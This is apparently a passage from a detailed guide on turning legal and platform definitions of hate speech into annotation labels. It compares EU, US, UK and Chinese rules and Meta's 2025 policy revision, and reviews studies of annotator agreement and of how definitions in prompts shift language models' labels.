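They never reached unanimity. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November 2026, proposes to withdraw initiatives that lack enough support in the Parliament and the Council. *EU planerar direktiv mot näthat* (Alexandersson, 2026), published on a Swedish site that campaigns for internet freedom, quotes the reason given for this withdrawal: "Alignment with the discontinued work on the matter in Council". The Commission added that it was considering a directive on online incitement to violence and hatred.

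In its counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026, the European Commission wrote that it was considering a law to harmonise the definition of hate offences committed online. According to a footnote, EU criminal law now covers racist and xenophobic offences under a 2008 decision, and online incitement based on gender under a 2024 directive on violence against women. The EU therefore has no common criminal definition of hate offences based on sexual orientation, disability or age.

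Critics see the new plan as a way around the governments that blocked the old one. Alexandersson points out that a directive might need only a qualified majority in the Council if the Commission can find another legal basis for it. In a follow-up, *Vill EU centralisera kampen mot näthat?*, Alexandersson asks which acts and groups the directive would add, and why online speech needs its own criminal law when the 2008 decision already applies there. Nobody can answer the first question until the Commission publishes a text, so dataset builders can't yet prepare for the directive.

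spiked's *The EU’s war on free speech is only just getting started* (2026), an opinion piece by Adina Portaru, argues that the 2021 plan would have spread the worst national laws across the bloc. Its main example is Päivi Räsänen, a Finnish member of parliament convicted over a church booklet that criticised same-sex relationships. The case does show how far a hate speech law can reach. But Finland convicted Räsänen under its own law, without any EU rule on sexual orientation, and the withdrawn proposal would not have created a crime by itself. Its effect would have depended on a definition that nobody had written.

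EU law also has a much broader list of grounds outside criminal law. The Commission's 2021 paper notes that video-sharing platforms must act against hate speech based on any ground in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including political opinion, language and property. A post calling a party's supporters vermin could therefore be a matter for a video platform's regulator even if EU law does not require member states to criminalise it.

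### American law and the limits of a legal label

American law has no general category of hate speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader and held that a state can't punish advocacy of violence unless the speaker aims to produce imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. The government can also punish threats, but since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors must show at least that the speaker recklessly ignored the risk that others would see the words as a threat of violence.

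A dataset labelled strictly by American criminal law would mark threats and a little incitement as illegal, and most racist abuse as lawful.

American states can still regulate how platforms handle complaints. MediaPost's *NY Court Approves Law Requiring Platforms To Accept 'Hate Speech' Reports* (2026) reports that New York's highest court backed a law requiring social platforms to accept complaints about offensive speech and disclose how they deal with them, even when the First Amendment protects the posts. The law defines "hateful conduct" as using a platform to vilify, humiliate or incite violence against a group because of a characteristic such as race, religion, disability or gender identity. A team could use that definition for a label, but it should not call the label "illegal in New York".

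### Ofcom's guidance on illegal content

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to deal with illegal content, although their moderators have far less evidence than a court. The communications regulator, Ofcom, published its Illegal Content Judgements Guidance in December 2024 to help platforms decide what is illegal.

The Act sets a lower standard than a criminal trial. A platform should treat a post as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of an offence is present, including the speaker's state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. It needs to consider only the information reasonably available to it. If a bot posted the content, the state of mind that counts is that of the person who controls the bot.

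This makes the law more usable for labelling, but not simpler. Suppose one post calls a religion's followers stupid and another calls an ethnic group stupid. The first isn't threatening, so it can't be the offence of stirring up religious hatred, and the Public Order Act expressly protects ridicule and insult of religions and their followers. The second is insulting, so the annotator must then ask whether the writer meant to stir up racial hatred or was likely to do so. An annotation guideline based on English law therefore needs separate tests for race and religion, although most people would probably expect one rule for both.

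Ofcom divides the most serious illegal content into 17 kinds, which platforms must consider when they assess their risks. Hate is one kind, and harassment, stalking, threats and abuse are another. But Ofcom's guidance on judging whether content is illegal covers both in one chapter, because the offences overlap heavily. A moderator who finds a post illegal as abuse does not need to decide whether it is also illegal as hate, since the post comes down either way. Combining the two kinds in a training dataset would lose information, because the same label would cover a racist threat and a threat between former business partners.

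The guidance also lets platforms avoid many of these judgements by writing terms of service broad enough to ban everything that is illegal in Britain. A platform that does this enforces its own rule, so the posts it labels as violations include lawful ones as well. Anyone who reuses the labels needs to know whether the platform judged posts against the law or against its own terms.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

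The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, leaves the definition of illegal hate speech to other EU and national laws and regulates how platforms handle content. It requires platforms to explain each moderation decision to the affected user, and all but the smallest must also send the explanation to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023.

For each decision, the platform chooses a category from a fixed list. The original list had 14 categories, including "illegal or harmful speech", "violence", "risk for public security" and "scope of platform service". Platforms could add more specific keywords, such as hate speech, discrimination or defamation. Since July 2025 the list has matched the templates for platforms' transparency reports, and it now includes cyber violence.

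The categories overlap, which would make labelling harder for annotators. Hate speech is a keyword under "illegal or harmful speech", but general incitement to violence or hatred is a keyword under "violence", so a post urging readers to attack a minority fits both. "Illegal or harmful" also combines a legal finding with a judgement about harm, though the platform records separately whether it acted because of the law or its own terms.

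Drolsbach and Pröllochs analysed 156 million decisions from two months of 2023 and found that platforms used the system very differently. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X, and X reported using no automated moderation. Content outside the scope of a platform's service was among the most common reasons given for decisions. This category mostly records that a platform didn't want the content, without indicating whether it was harmful.

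Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci then examined all 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that platforms only partly followed the database's structure, that a sizeable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X had the most inconsistencies. They also faulted the database for not accommodating some of what platforms needed to report.

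These studies describe the first few months, and the 2025 changes may have helped. But sharing a list of category names didn't make the platforms' labels consistent, because each platform mapped its own rules to the list differently. The database also leaves out the posts, so nobody can relabel a sample to check. It is useful for choosing category names that European regulators will recognise, but it can't supply gold labels.

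### China's content rules

China's rules cover much more than attacks on people. The country's internet regulator put the Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem into force in March 2020. They divide unwanted content into two levels. Illegal content includes subverting state power, harming the nation's honour, defaming heroes and martyrs, promoting terrorism, inciting ethnic hatred or discrimination, and spreading rumours that disrupt economic or social order. The lower level is "negative" content, which producers and platforms should guard against, including sensational headlines, vulgarity, and incitement to discrimination against groups of people or regions.

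Under the two levels, the rental post would be illegal content if the group is an ethnic minority, but negative content if the group is people from a particular province. Abuse based on regional prejudice is familiar in China, but few Western lists include it. An annotator using the EU's criminal grounds would probably leave the post about people from a province unlabelled.

China's ban on rumours that disrupt public order has no close counterpart in the other systems. China can prohibit a post, such as a false claim that a local bank is about to fail, on the grounds of disorder alone. In Germany, the offence that requires a risk of disturbing the public peace also requires an attack on a group or its members. British law comes closest because it prohibits some false messages, but only if the sender knows the message is false and intends it to cause real psychological or physical harm.

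For AI systems, China has a more detailed list. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services, took effect in November 2025. An annex lists 31 risks in training data and model outputs, in five groups:

- Eight violations of "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violence or pornography.
- Nine kinds of discrimination, by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health and other factors.
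- Five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property.
- Seven violations of other people's rights, including their privacy and reputation.
- Two failures of accuracy or reliability in services that need a high standard, such as medical information.

The discrimination group is easy to compare with other taxonomies because each risk names a ground of discrimination. The group includes occupation and health, which the EU's criminal minimum doesn't. It doesn't name sexual orientation, though "other factors" could cover it.

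The boundary between the groups is less clear. Ethnic hatred falls under violations of core socialist values and ethnic discrimination falls under discrimination, so a post that both insults a minority and calls for its exclusion fits both groups. The values group also includes both criticism of the political system and incitement to terrorism, so merging the whole group into a single "harmful" label would train a classifier to treat the two as the same kind of content. Anyone combining Chinese data with data from elsewhere should keep the 31 specific labels and decide separately which ones to use.

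### Platform policy and Meta's 2025 revision

Platforms can change their rules without parliamentary approval. On 7 January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, revised its policy on hate speech and renamed it "hateful conduct". The policy still prohibited direct attacks on people over characteristics such as race, religion, disability and sexual orientation, but Meta changed what counts as an attack.

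| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calling gay or transgender people mentally ill | Prohibited as an insult | Allowed, through an exception for "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation" |
| Arguing that women should not be soldiers, police officers or teachers | Prohibited as a call for economic exclusion | Allowed. The same arguments about gay people are allowed when they rest on religious beliefs |
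| Comparing women to household objects or property | Named as a prohibited comparison | No longer named |

Meta also dropped a statement that hateful speech may promote violence offline.

An annotator correctly applying Meta's policy would have marked "Women should not be allowed to join the police" as a violation on 6 January but as permitted two days later. If two annotators' labels from those days went into one dataset without dates, the difference would look like ordinary annotator disagreement. The rental post was prohibited both before and after the change if the group was an ethnic minority, since Meta kept its general ban on calls for exclusion.

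Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, defended the revision by arguing that the old rules restricted ordinary political debate about immigration and gender. He thought it wrong that people could say things on television or in Congress but not on Meta's platforms. He also argued that moderation had become too error-prone. Meta was removing millions of items a day, and he estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes.

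The argument about debate has some force on the question of who should serve in the army, which legislatures do discuss. It is weaker for calling gay people mentally ill, which is more often an insult than a policy position. The error rate is also a poor reason to change the definition, because a platform can reduce mistaken removals by relying less on automated flags or requiring more confidence before it acts. Meta announced changes of that kind at the same time.

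Gay rights groups objected that the revision exposed their members to abuse. They also complained that protection had become unequal, and the text supports them, because the exception for allegations of mental illness covers gender and sexual orientation but not race or religion. The exception also makes the policy harder to apply, since annotators must now identify the basis of an insult before they can judge it. A post that attacks a gay Muslim, for example, may not make the basis clear.

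In April 2025, the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and publishing nothing about any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. The Board also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy.

Meta reported the following month that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, while bullying and harassment had risen slightly. Those figures can't settle the argument, because Meta measures harmful content by counting posts that break its current rules. A post that the revision permitted no longer counts as harmful, however many people see it. A fair comparison would need samples of posts from before and after the change, all labelled under the same version of the policy.

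### Choosing a basis for labels

Law has the best claim to legitimacy, at least where voters can replace lawmakers, and it usually changes slowly. It is the natural basis for a tool that finds posts a platform must remove in a particular country. But labelling posts by legal definitions requires lawyers, and the labels rarely carry over to other countries.

A regulator's guidance is better suited to people who have to decide from limited information. Trained annotators could plausibly apply Ofcom's standard of reasonable inference, and a platform that follows it can defend its decisions to the regulator. The guidance still has the oddities of the law it is based on, such as the different tests for race and religion. Broad reporting categories like those in the EU database are useful for summarising existing labels, but they are too loose to guide annotators' decisions.

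Platform policies are usually the easiest to label from. They describe what a post contains, give examples and apply in many countries. A classifier that enforces a platform's rules has to use them anyway. But a company can rewrite its policies suddenly, for commercial or political reasons, and outsiders have little say.

For most moderation classifiers, platform policy is therefore the right starting point, with national law added as a separate label where removal is compulsory. The team should save a dated copy of the policy and record which version each annotator used. It also helps to record the group attacked and the type of attack, such as a threat, an insult or a call for exclusion. When Meta began to allow arguments for keeping women out of the police, a team with those records could have found and reviewed the affected posts without rereading everything, which would have been necessary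 if it had stored only "violates policy".

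## Turning a definition into questions an annotator can answer

Laws and platform policies usually combine several tests in one sentence. To apply the EU Framework Decision, for example, an annotator has to decide whom a post attacks, whether the law protects that group and whether the post incites hatred or violence. If annotators give only one overall answer, the team can't tell which test they disagreed about. The team can instead split the definition into yes-or-no questions and work out the label from the answers.

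In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020) turned the Framework Decision's definition into questions about a post's target and conduct. Annotators judged whether the post refers to a group defined by race, religion or another listed characteristic, or to someone as a member of such a group, and whether it incites hatred or violence. A post counts as punishable only if it meets both tests.

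The researchers first tried the questions on 156 invented German posts, because prosecutors were taking part and would have had to investigate real ones. Laypeople who read the German statute and judged whether each post was punishable agreed very little. When laypeople answered the separate questions instead, they agreed more with one another and with the prosecutors. Two laypeople then labelled 1,000 posts, and a lawyer labelled 101 of them using the same questions.

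| Label | Kappa between the laypeople | Kappa between each layperson and the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Target group | 0.53 | 0.52 and 0.70 |
| Incites violence | 0.56 | 0.64 and 0.74 |
| Incites hatred | 0.11 | 0.39 and 0.00 |
| Punishable | 0.33 | 0.43 and 0.37 |

Zufall and colleagues conclude that people agree on the facts but disagree on the interpretation. That doesn't quite fit their method, since "punishable" follows automatically from the other answers. The kappa for "punishable" is probably low partly because only 40 of the 1,000 posts received that label. The scores for inciting hatred are even less certain, because only 14 posts qualified. Still, it is plausible that annotators find hatred harder to judge than violence. "Burn" and "shoot" name physical acts. The test for hatred, taken from German case law, is whether a post could create or intensify a hostile attitude and whether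 the writer meant it to.

### The parts of a definition

With advice from an expert in law and social science, Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, identified five things that a definition should settle:

- **Target groups.** Which groups does the definition protect?
- **Dominance.** Does it cover attacks on socially dominant groups?
- **Perpetrator.** Does it matter who is speaking, for example whether the writer belongs to the group?
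- **Negative reference.** What must the post contain, such as a slur or a stereotype?
- **Consequences.** What must the post do or encourage, such as insult, discrimination or violence?

A team can leave a criterion open, but it should do so on purpose. Dominance is easy to overlook. If someone in a Welsh village writes that English people should not be allowed to rent there, the post names a nationality, but annotators may disagree about whether the English need protection. *The Alignment of Large Language Models’ Responses to Subjective Variations* (Bunovska, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applied the five criteria to Bulgarian law, Croatian law and Meta's policy. None of the three specified whether attacks on dominant groups count.

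*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) compares 20 definitions from research, platforms, official documents and chatbots, and identifies 14 elements across them.

| Layer | Elements |
|---|---|
| Basic | The form of communication, the target, the hostile content, and a link between the hostility and a characteristic of the group |
| Detail about the basics | Which forms count, who counts as a member of the group (including people wrongly thought to belong), which kinds of attack count, and a list of characteristics |
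| Additional | Harm to society, harm to individuals, exceptions, implicit hate, examples, and references to laws |

Hate speech differs from ordinary abuse because it is linked to a group characteristic. Calling a politician the dumbest in the country is offensive, but it isn't hate speech unless the writer is attacking the politician as a member of a group.

Annotators often need the additional elements most, since many of their disagreements concern quotations and hints. Yet Melis and colleagues found that only one of the 20 definitions, Facebook's, includes exceptions, and only one, generated by Google's Gemini, describes implicit hate. Their coding of implicit hate is debatable, because another definition covers language that "explicitly or implicitly threatens" people. Still, a team that adopts a published definition will probably have to write these parts itself.

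*Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It covers 493 definitions: 116 from laws, 278 from platform and company policies, 49 from Wikipedia, 29 from research papers and 21 from dictionaries. The platform figure is inflated because it counts many translations of nine companies' policies.

The researchers used componential analysis, a technique from linguistics that describes a term by the features it has or lacks. Three annotators marked which components appeared in each definition, and the team grouped the components under the target, the intent and the act. To limit guesswork, annotators marked "harm" only if the definition contained that word or a derivative such as "harmful", while "hurt" was a separate component. This rule makes the coding easier to repeat, but it exaggerates differences between definitions that use synonyms.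 Agreement between the annotators was still only 0.64 (average kappa), mostly because one of them had missed a word.

### Borrowed definitions

Korre and colleagues examined 30 research papers and found that 17 had borrowed their definition from another paper, a law or a platform policy. They warn that such borrowing often ignores the culture in question, but they didn't count how many of the 17 had adapted the definition.

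Their main example is a dataset of tweets in Levantine Arabic, which people speak in countries such as Syria and Jordan. Its creators took their definition from an encyclopedia of the American constitution. The definition is almost the same as HatEval's and covers disparagement based on race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and other characteristics. The laws the researchers collected from Syria, Jordan and Israel don't mention gender or sexual orientation, and Syria's mentions only race.

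The definition doesn't match local law, but it may still suit the dataset. Syrians may well recognise sexist abuse as hateful even though the law leaves it out. A better check would be to ask local annotators which groups people attack and which insults they use, as Lee and colleagues did when collecting posts for CREHate.

Korre and colleagues also gave the four definitions to Meta's language model Llama 3 and asked it to label 500 English posts from the social network Gab. The model scored an F1 of 0.74 with the Israeli and Syrian laws but only 0.32 with the borrowed definition. The posts weren't Levantine, so the test can't show which definition suits the region. It does show that the model didn't apply the definitions literally. The borrowed definition covers the most characteristics, but the model appears to have flagged only about 55 posts with it, far fewer than with the Syrian law.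 The researchers counted refusals as "not hateful", so the model may have refused to judge some of the unflagged posts.

### Does the definition change a model's labels?

Researchers can test how much a definition matters by giving a model the same posts with different definitions in the prompt. Several have done this with HateCheck, a set of short posts written to test particular cases, such as threats, slurs and quoted insults.

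Bunovska tested six definitions on 3,634 posts from an extended version of HateCheck: the two national laws, Meta's and Reddit's policies, and two definitions built from the criteria of Khurana and colleagues. Adding a definition to the prompt changed 7.0% to 9.9% of the labels from the model Flan-T5-XL and 5.1% to 7.2% of those from Qwen2.5-3B.

Bunovska also determined the correct label for every post under each definition by checking whether the definition covered the parts of the post. Most of the changes in the models' labels were corrections, except when Qwen received Meta's policy, but the models corrected far too few labels. Bulgaria's law doesn't cover attacks based on gender, disability or sexual orientation, so many of the posts are not hate speech under it. Without a definition, Flan-T5 wrongly flagged 66% of the posts that weren't hate speech under the law, and it still flagged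 54% with the law in its prompt, so it mostly kept applying a broader idea of hate speech.

*What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (Dragomir, 2026), another Delft thesis, tested seven definitions on 3,728 posts using two models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen gave the same answer under all seven definitions for about 80% of the posts. Of the seven, the wording of Croatia's law led Llama 3 to flag the most harmless posts and Qwen to flag the fewest. Qwen missed 469 of the 2,563 hateful posts when given the Croatian law, but only 89 when given Reddit's policy.

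On the Gab posts, Korre and colleagues compared three more definitions: the dataset's own, a detailed one from Wikipedia and a general one from a dictionary. Switching between any two changed 48 to 54 of Llama 3's 500 labels. Llama 3 did best with the most detailed definition, with an F1 of 0.78, but Mistral 7B did worst with it.

Melis and colleagues tested how adding one sentence to a prompt changes which posts a model flags. They gave Mistral a basic definition of hate speech and a list of characteristics, then added either a sentence excluding attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions, or one including implicit hate speech, for example through irony or coded language. With the exclusion, Mistral wrongly flagged 23% of harmless posts that resemble hate speech, compared with 28% with the sentence about implicit hate. But it also missed 29% of hateful posts with altered spelling,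 compared with 20%. Neither sentence mentions spelling, so the exclusion probably made the model less likely to flag posts in general.

Paraphrasing a definition may also affect a model's performance. Llama 3's macro-F1 on one dataset was 0.742 with one definition and 0.707 with another that, according to Melis and colleagues, contained the same elements. Part of this gap could be due to chance, since the model changed its answer on about a tenth of the posts when the researchers repeated the test.

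These scores are hard to interpret because only Bunovska relabelled the posts. In the other experiments, a model that correctly followed a narrower definition would have scored lower. The models are also small and date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may follow definitions more closely. A team can check this by testing a model on posts whose labels should change under the new definition. A high overall score doesn't show that the model follows the new definition, because most posts get the same label under both.

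### What the Rabat factors require

Splitting a definition into questions also shows which ones an annotator cannot answer. Of the six factors in the Rabat test for criminal incitement, an annotator can judge only content and form from the post alone, though metadata can help with three of the others.

| Factor | Source of the answer | What a team can record |
|---|---|---|
| Content and form | The post | Insults, threats, calls for action and how direct they are |
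| Extent | Metadata | Views, shares and whether the post was public |
| Speaker | Metadata, in part | Follower count and any public office |
| Context | Metadata and local knowledge | Date and place, with a note on events there at the time |
| Intent | Cannot be labelled reliably | Whether the writer states an aim |
| Likelihood of harm | Cannot be labelled reliably | Only the facts above, which a lawyer could weigh later |

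Metadata also has limits. A post with ten views when the team collects it may have a million a week later, and a follower count doesn't show whether the followers would act on what they read. A team could ask annotators to guess intent and likelihood, but even if they agreed, the team would have no correct answer to check their guesses against.

An annotator therefore can't establish from the text alone that a post is illegal. Ruling out an offence is often easier. If a post insults women but no racial, religious or ethnic group, it falls outside the Framework Decision regardless of who wrote it or what happened next, though an annotator could miss a code word for a protected group. A team can use the text to discard posts that clearly don't qualify and send the rest to a lawyer. The label "punishable" in the dataset of Zufall and colleagues is best read to mean that a post's wording meets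 the legal tests annotators can apply.

### What happens when legal experts label posts

In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked three people to judge whether each of 100 tweets labelled hateful in the HatEval dataset was prosecutable in Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. The three were a doctoral student in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and someone with a master's degree in European law.

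| Law | Average kappa | Tweets all three called prosecutable | Tweets none called prosecutable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.19 | 4 | 48 |
| Italy | 0.42 | 9 | 58 |
| United Kingdom | 0.43 | 8 | 59 |

Without knowing a tweet's context, the experts had trouble deciding whether it could incite violence. They disagreed about "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two saw no clear racial motive, while the third considered the political climate and the reference to the wall on the Mexican border, and called the tweet prosecutable. The researchers accept both readings and say the guidelines should have specified whether to consider political background.

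The German prosecutors in the study by Zufall and colleagues agreed much more. They came from one specialist office and applied a law they used at work, while the three experts read translations of laws from several countries. The prosecutors also judged invented posts, which may have been clearer than real tweets. Legal training probably helps most when people share experience of applying the same law, so any three people with law degrees won't necessarily be as consistent. Expert labelling is also slow, as each expert needed about ten hours to study the laws and judge the 100 tweets.

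*Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023) uses eleven definitions from Canada's Criminal Code, Canadian human rights codes and the policies of five social media platforms. Ten law students labelled 488 posts, with at least three students per post, and could answer "violates", "does not violate" or "unclear". By majority vote, 22 posts violated at least one definition and 28 were unclear. The "unclear" option keeps posts that need more context separate from harmless ones.

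In one post, a user asked why anyone would give a loan to "someone who can be deported at will". Luo and colleagues call this discrimination but not hate speech, because in their view the legal concept requires directly insulting, dehumanising or humiliating someone over a protected characteristic. After long debate, they removed discrimination policies from their set of definitions. By the same reasoning, the post about not renting to a group wouldn't be hate speech either. Meta's policy, however, treats calls for exclusion as attacks in themselves. A dataset needs a separate discrimination label because, without one, annotators would have to label the loan post as either hate speech or harmless content.

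### The rental post under four standards

A short decision tree can show where definitions diverge. For each standard, an annotator answers these questions in order and stops at the first "no":

1. Does the post refer to a group of people, or to someone as a member of one?
2. Does the standard protect that group?
3. Does the post do what the standard describes?
4. If the standard also requires facts from outside the post, does the team have them?

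US law has no list of protected groups for speech, so the annotator skips to the third question. The table applies the decision tree to "People from [group] should not be allowed to rent here", where the group is an ethnic minority. The last column shows a rule a team might write to label calls for unequal treatment as discrimination.

| Question | UN working definition | EU Framework Decision | US law on incitement | Unequal-treatment rule |
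|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A group? | Yes | Yes | Skipped | Yes |
| 2. Protected? | Yes, by ethnicity | Yes, by ethnic origin | Skipped | Yes, if the team lists ethnicity |
| 3. Described conduct? | Yes, discriminatory language | Probably not, as it doesn't clearly incite hatred or violence | No, it doesn't urge imminent lawbreaking | Yes, it asks for a group to be denied housing |
| 4. Outside facts? | None required | Not reached | Not reached | None required |
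| Label | Hate speech | Probably not punishable | Protected opinion | Discrimination |

For an ethnic minority, the answers differ at the third question. The EU verdict is the least certain. The test that Zufall and colleagues took from German case law requires more than rejection or contempt, and the post makes no hostile claim about the group. However, they describe preventing segregation as one purpose of the law, and keeping a minority out of housing is a form of segregation, so a prosecutor could argue that the law covers the post. Annotators should probably still answer "no" unless the post contains something more hostile, just as Zufall and colleagues resolve doubts about irony in the writer's favour.

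The American verdict doesn't depend on how hostile the post is towards the group. *Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter* (2019) cites a broader contrast between US law, which mainly penalises speech that targets individuals, and European law, which also covers speech that targets groups. Making the rental post insulting might therefore change the EU verdict but not the American one.

If the group is "refugees", the answers diverge earlier. A post targeting them fails the Framework Decision's test at the second question, because Zufall and colleagues treat "refugees" and "foreigners" as too general to identify a race, nationality or ethnic group. Foreigners and migrants were the most common target in their 1,000 posts, so this affects a lot of content. The UN definition could cover refugees under "other identity factor", and the unequal-treatment rule covers them if the team has listed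 them.

Annotators should therefore record the group, not only whether the standard protects it. If they record "refugees" only as "unprotected", the team can't reuse the answer under a different list of protected groups.

### Violent implication

Violent implication needs its own questions because a post can suggest physical harm without naming a protected group. A veiled threat against a neighbour is violent but isn't hate speech. The examples below are invented, except the one about synagogues, which Zufall and colleagues classed as inciting violence.

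| Form | Question | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Does the writer suggest that they or their allies will hurt someone? | "We know which door is yours. Sleep well." | "We'll see you in court." |
| Praise | Does the writer approve of physical harm, real or imagined? | "Whoever torched that hostel deserves a medal." | "Police have arrested a man over the hostel fire." |
| Wish or encouragement | Does the writer want harm to happen, or urge others to cause it? | "Still too few synagogues on fire." | "I hope their party loses every seat." |
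| Dehumanising language | Does the writer liken people to something that others kill or remove, and hint at doing so? | "[Group] are rats. Time to call pest control." | "[Group] are rats." |

The last example in the table doesn't suggest an action, but it is still dehumanising, and under most definitions it is hate speech. Some teams may prefer to treat all such comparisons as violent, on the grounds that they make violence easier to accept, but annotators can't check a long-term effect in a single post. Recording dehumanising language separately lets the team decide later whether to count it as violent. If a post states the violence outright, as in "shoot them all", annotators should mark it as explicit so that a classifier trained on implied violence doesn't learn mainly from obvious cases.

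Annotators also need a rule for calls to expel people. Zufall and colleagues count violent expulsion as violence, and their examples include a call to hunt people down and deport them. "Deport them all" is harder to label, because a government can deport people through legal procedures. A workable rule is to label a post as violent if it suggests a mob or physical attack, and to label other calls for removal as exclusion.

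Annotators then have to separate mentioning violence or hatred from endorsing it. Three questions cover most cases:

1. Are the violent or hateful words the writer's own, or is the writer quoting or describing someone else?
2. If they are someone else's, does the writer express a view of them?
3. Does the writer approve or disapprove?

Suppose three people share the sentence "Burn the hostel down". One adds "This was on my neighbour's wall, and I've called the police", which shows disapproval. Another adds "Finally, someone with courage", which endorses the threat. The third adds nothing, so the guideline needs a default label for ambiguous cases. "Unclear" is safer than "endorses" or "disapproves", and the person's other posts may settle the question if the team is allowed to look at them.

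Models have been much worse at this distinction than at recognising threats. In the tests by Melis and colleagues, Llama 3 misclassified 0.35% of direct threats on average, but 94% of posts that quoted hateful language to condemn it. In Dragomir's tests, Llama 3 with a basic definition correctly classified 3% of such posts as not hateful, an example being "Calling women cockroaches is such a horrible thing to do." A definition that explicitly excluded references to hate speech raised this to 22%, and Reddit's policy raised it to 34%. Qwen reached 47% with the explicit exclusion.

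Better wording therefore helped, but both models still got most of these posts wrong. Neither study tested the models with separate questions about quotation and approval, so we don't know whether splitting the task would help them as it helped Zufall and colleagues' lay annotators. Until a team has tested this on its own model, a person should check flagged posts that contain quotations, since many may come from people reporting abuse.

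## Building one set of categories and relabelling old data

Yes-or-no questions can settle a single label, but most moderation datasets need several, such as threats, insults and sexual content. The team building the dataset has to decide how those labels relate to each other and, if it wants to reuse older datasets, what to do with their existing labels.

### Where the categories come from

One option is to start from platform policies. Banko, MacKeen and Ray (2020), in *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content*, compared the rules of Discord, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, and added material from the ICCPR, civil society groups and health organisations. They avoided defining categories with adjectives like "hateful" or "toxic", and separated behaviours that call for different responses. A single "sexual content" label, for example, would not distinguish child sexual abuse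 material, which platforms in most countries must report to the police, from a crude sexual insult, which rarely has legal consequences.

Each category has criteria and exceptions. "Identity attack" includes calls to exclude a protected or vulnerable group, so it covers the post about not renting to an ethnic minority. It doesn't cover reclaimed slurs, attacks on institutions, or reports of what someone else said. Negative stereotypes go into a milder category, "identity misrepresentation".

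Banko and colleagues support detailed criteria with evidence from earlier datasets. In one project, annotators who read Twitter's definition of hate speech reached an alpha of 0.3 at best. Waseem and Hovy reported a kappa of 0.84 with an eleven-point definition. The projects used different posts and annotators, so the wording can't explain the whole gap. Despite the high kappa, classifiers trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets learned to associate football with sexism.

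Teams that start from similar policies can still organise them differently. In *Harmful YouTube Video Detection*, Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak (2024) point out that one taxonomy treats misinformation as an ideological harm and another treats it as a sociotechnical harm. They also object to taxonomies that mix categories based on content, intention and effect. They drew their own six categories from earlier taxonomies and the rules of YouTube, TikTok and Meta, and tried to use only what an annotator can observe. But one of the six, "addictive harms", is named after an effect and includes videos of online gameplay. Two teams could therefore report very different amounts of harmful video just because only one counted gameplay.

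AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, offers another ready-made list. It tests chatbots on 12 categories of hazard, including hate, violent crimes, privacy and specialised advice. Developers who use the list can compare their model with others tested on the same benchmark. A team labelling posts would have to adapt the list, because MLCommons wrote the categories for chatbots' answers. The specialised advice category, for example, is meant for cases where a user has asked the system for help.

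International agencies' frameworks tend to cover many harms but define them too loosely for annotators to use. In *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) started with a UN Population Fund framework on gender-based violence committed through technology and refined it into two tiers. The broad types in the first tier are doxxing (exposing someone's private details), harassment and hate speech, and threats and incitement. The second tier divides these into subtypes, such as derogation and sexual harassment. Women from the regions concerned used the scheme to label 3,022 posts.

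| Language | Agreement on the broad type (alpha) | Agreement on the subtype (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Levantine Arabic | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| African French | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Swahili | 0.47 | 0.62 |

So finer categories didn't always reduce agreement. The tiers also let the team use posts in its experiments when annotators agreed on the broad type but not the subtype.

Some subtypes hardly occurred outside one language. "Damning", which the team took from earlier work on Arabic, applied to 20 Arabic posts, one French post and no Swahili posts. A classifier can't learn a category from one example, but a team can count those posts under the broader type without relabelling them.

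Training on the new data helped models find more of the abuse. The best existing model caught 47% of the abusive Swahili posts, and a multilingual model trained on the new data caught 82%. The figures rose from 75% to 88% in French and from 69% to 84% in Arabic. This improvement didn't come from the tiers, because Zhang and colleagues reduced them to yes-or-no labels before training. However, the multilingual model also wrongly flagged 79% of the harmless French posts about women or gender minorities, compared with 46% to 60% for existing models.

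### Exclusive or overlapping categories

A team can allow one label per post or several. Single labels are easier to count and suit a queue in which each post goes to one specialist, but they work badly when a post fits two categories. Banko and colleagues give the example of "Time to shoot this" followed by a racial slur, which is both a threat of violence and an identity attack. "Time to shoot up this school" is only a threat. If only one label were allowed, two annotators who understood the first post perfectly could still choose different labels.

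Overlapping categories avoid that disagreement but give annotators and models more chances to miss a label. Singhal and Joshi (2026), in *When Words Wear Masks*, let annotators assign any of eight "impact" labels to a hateful post, and posts received about 1.8 labels on average. The best model had a macro-F1 of 0.83 on these labels, but it predicted a post's complete set correctly only 55% of the time.

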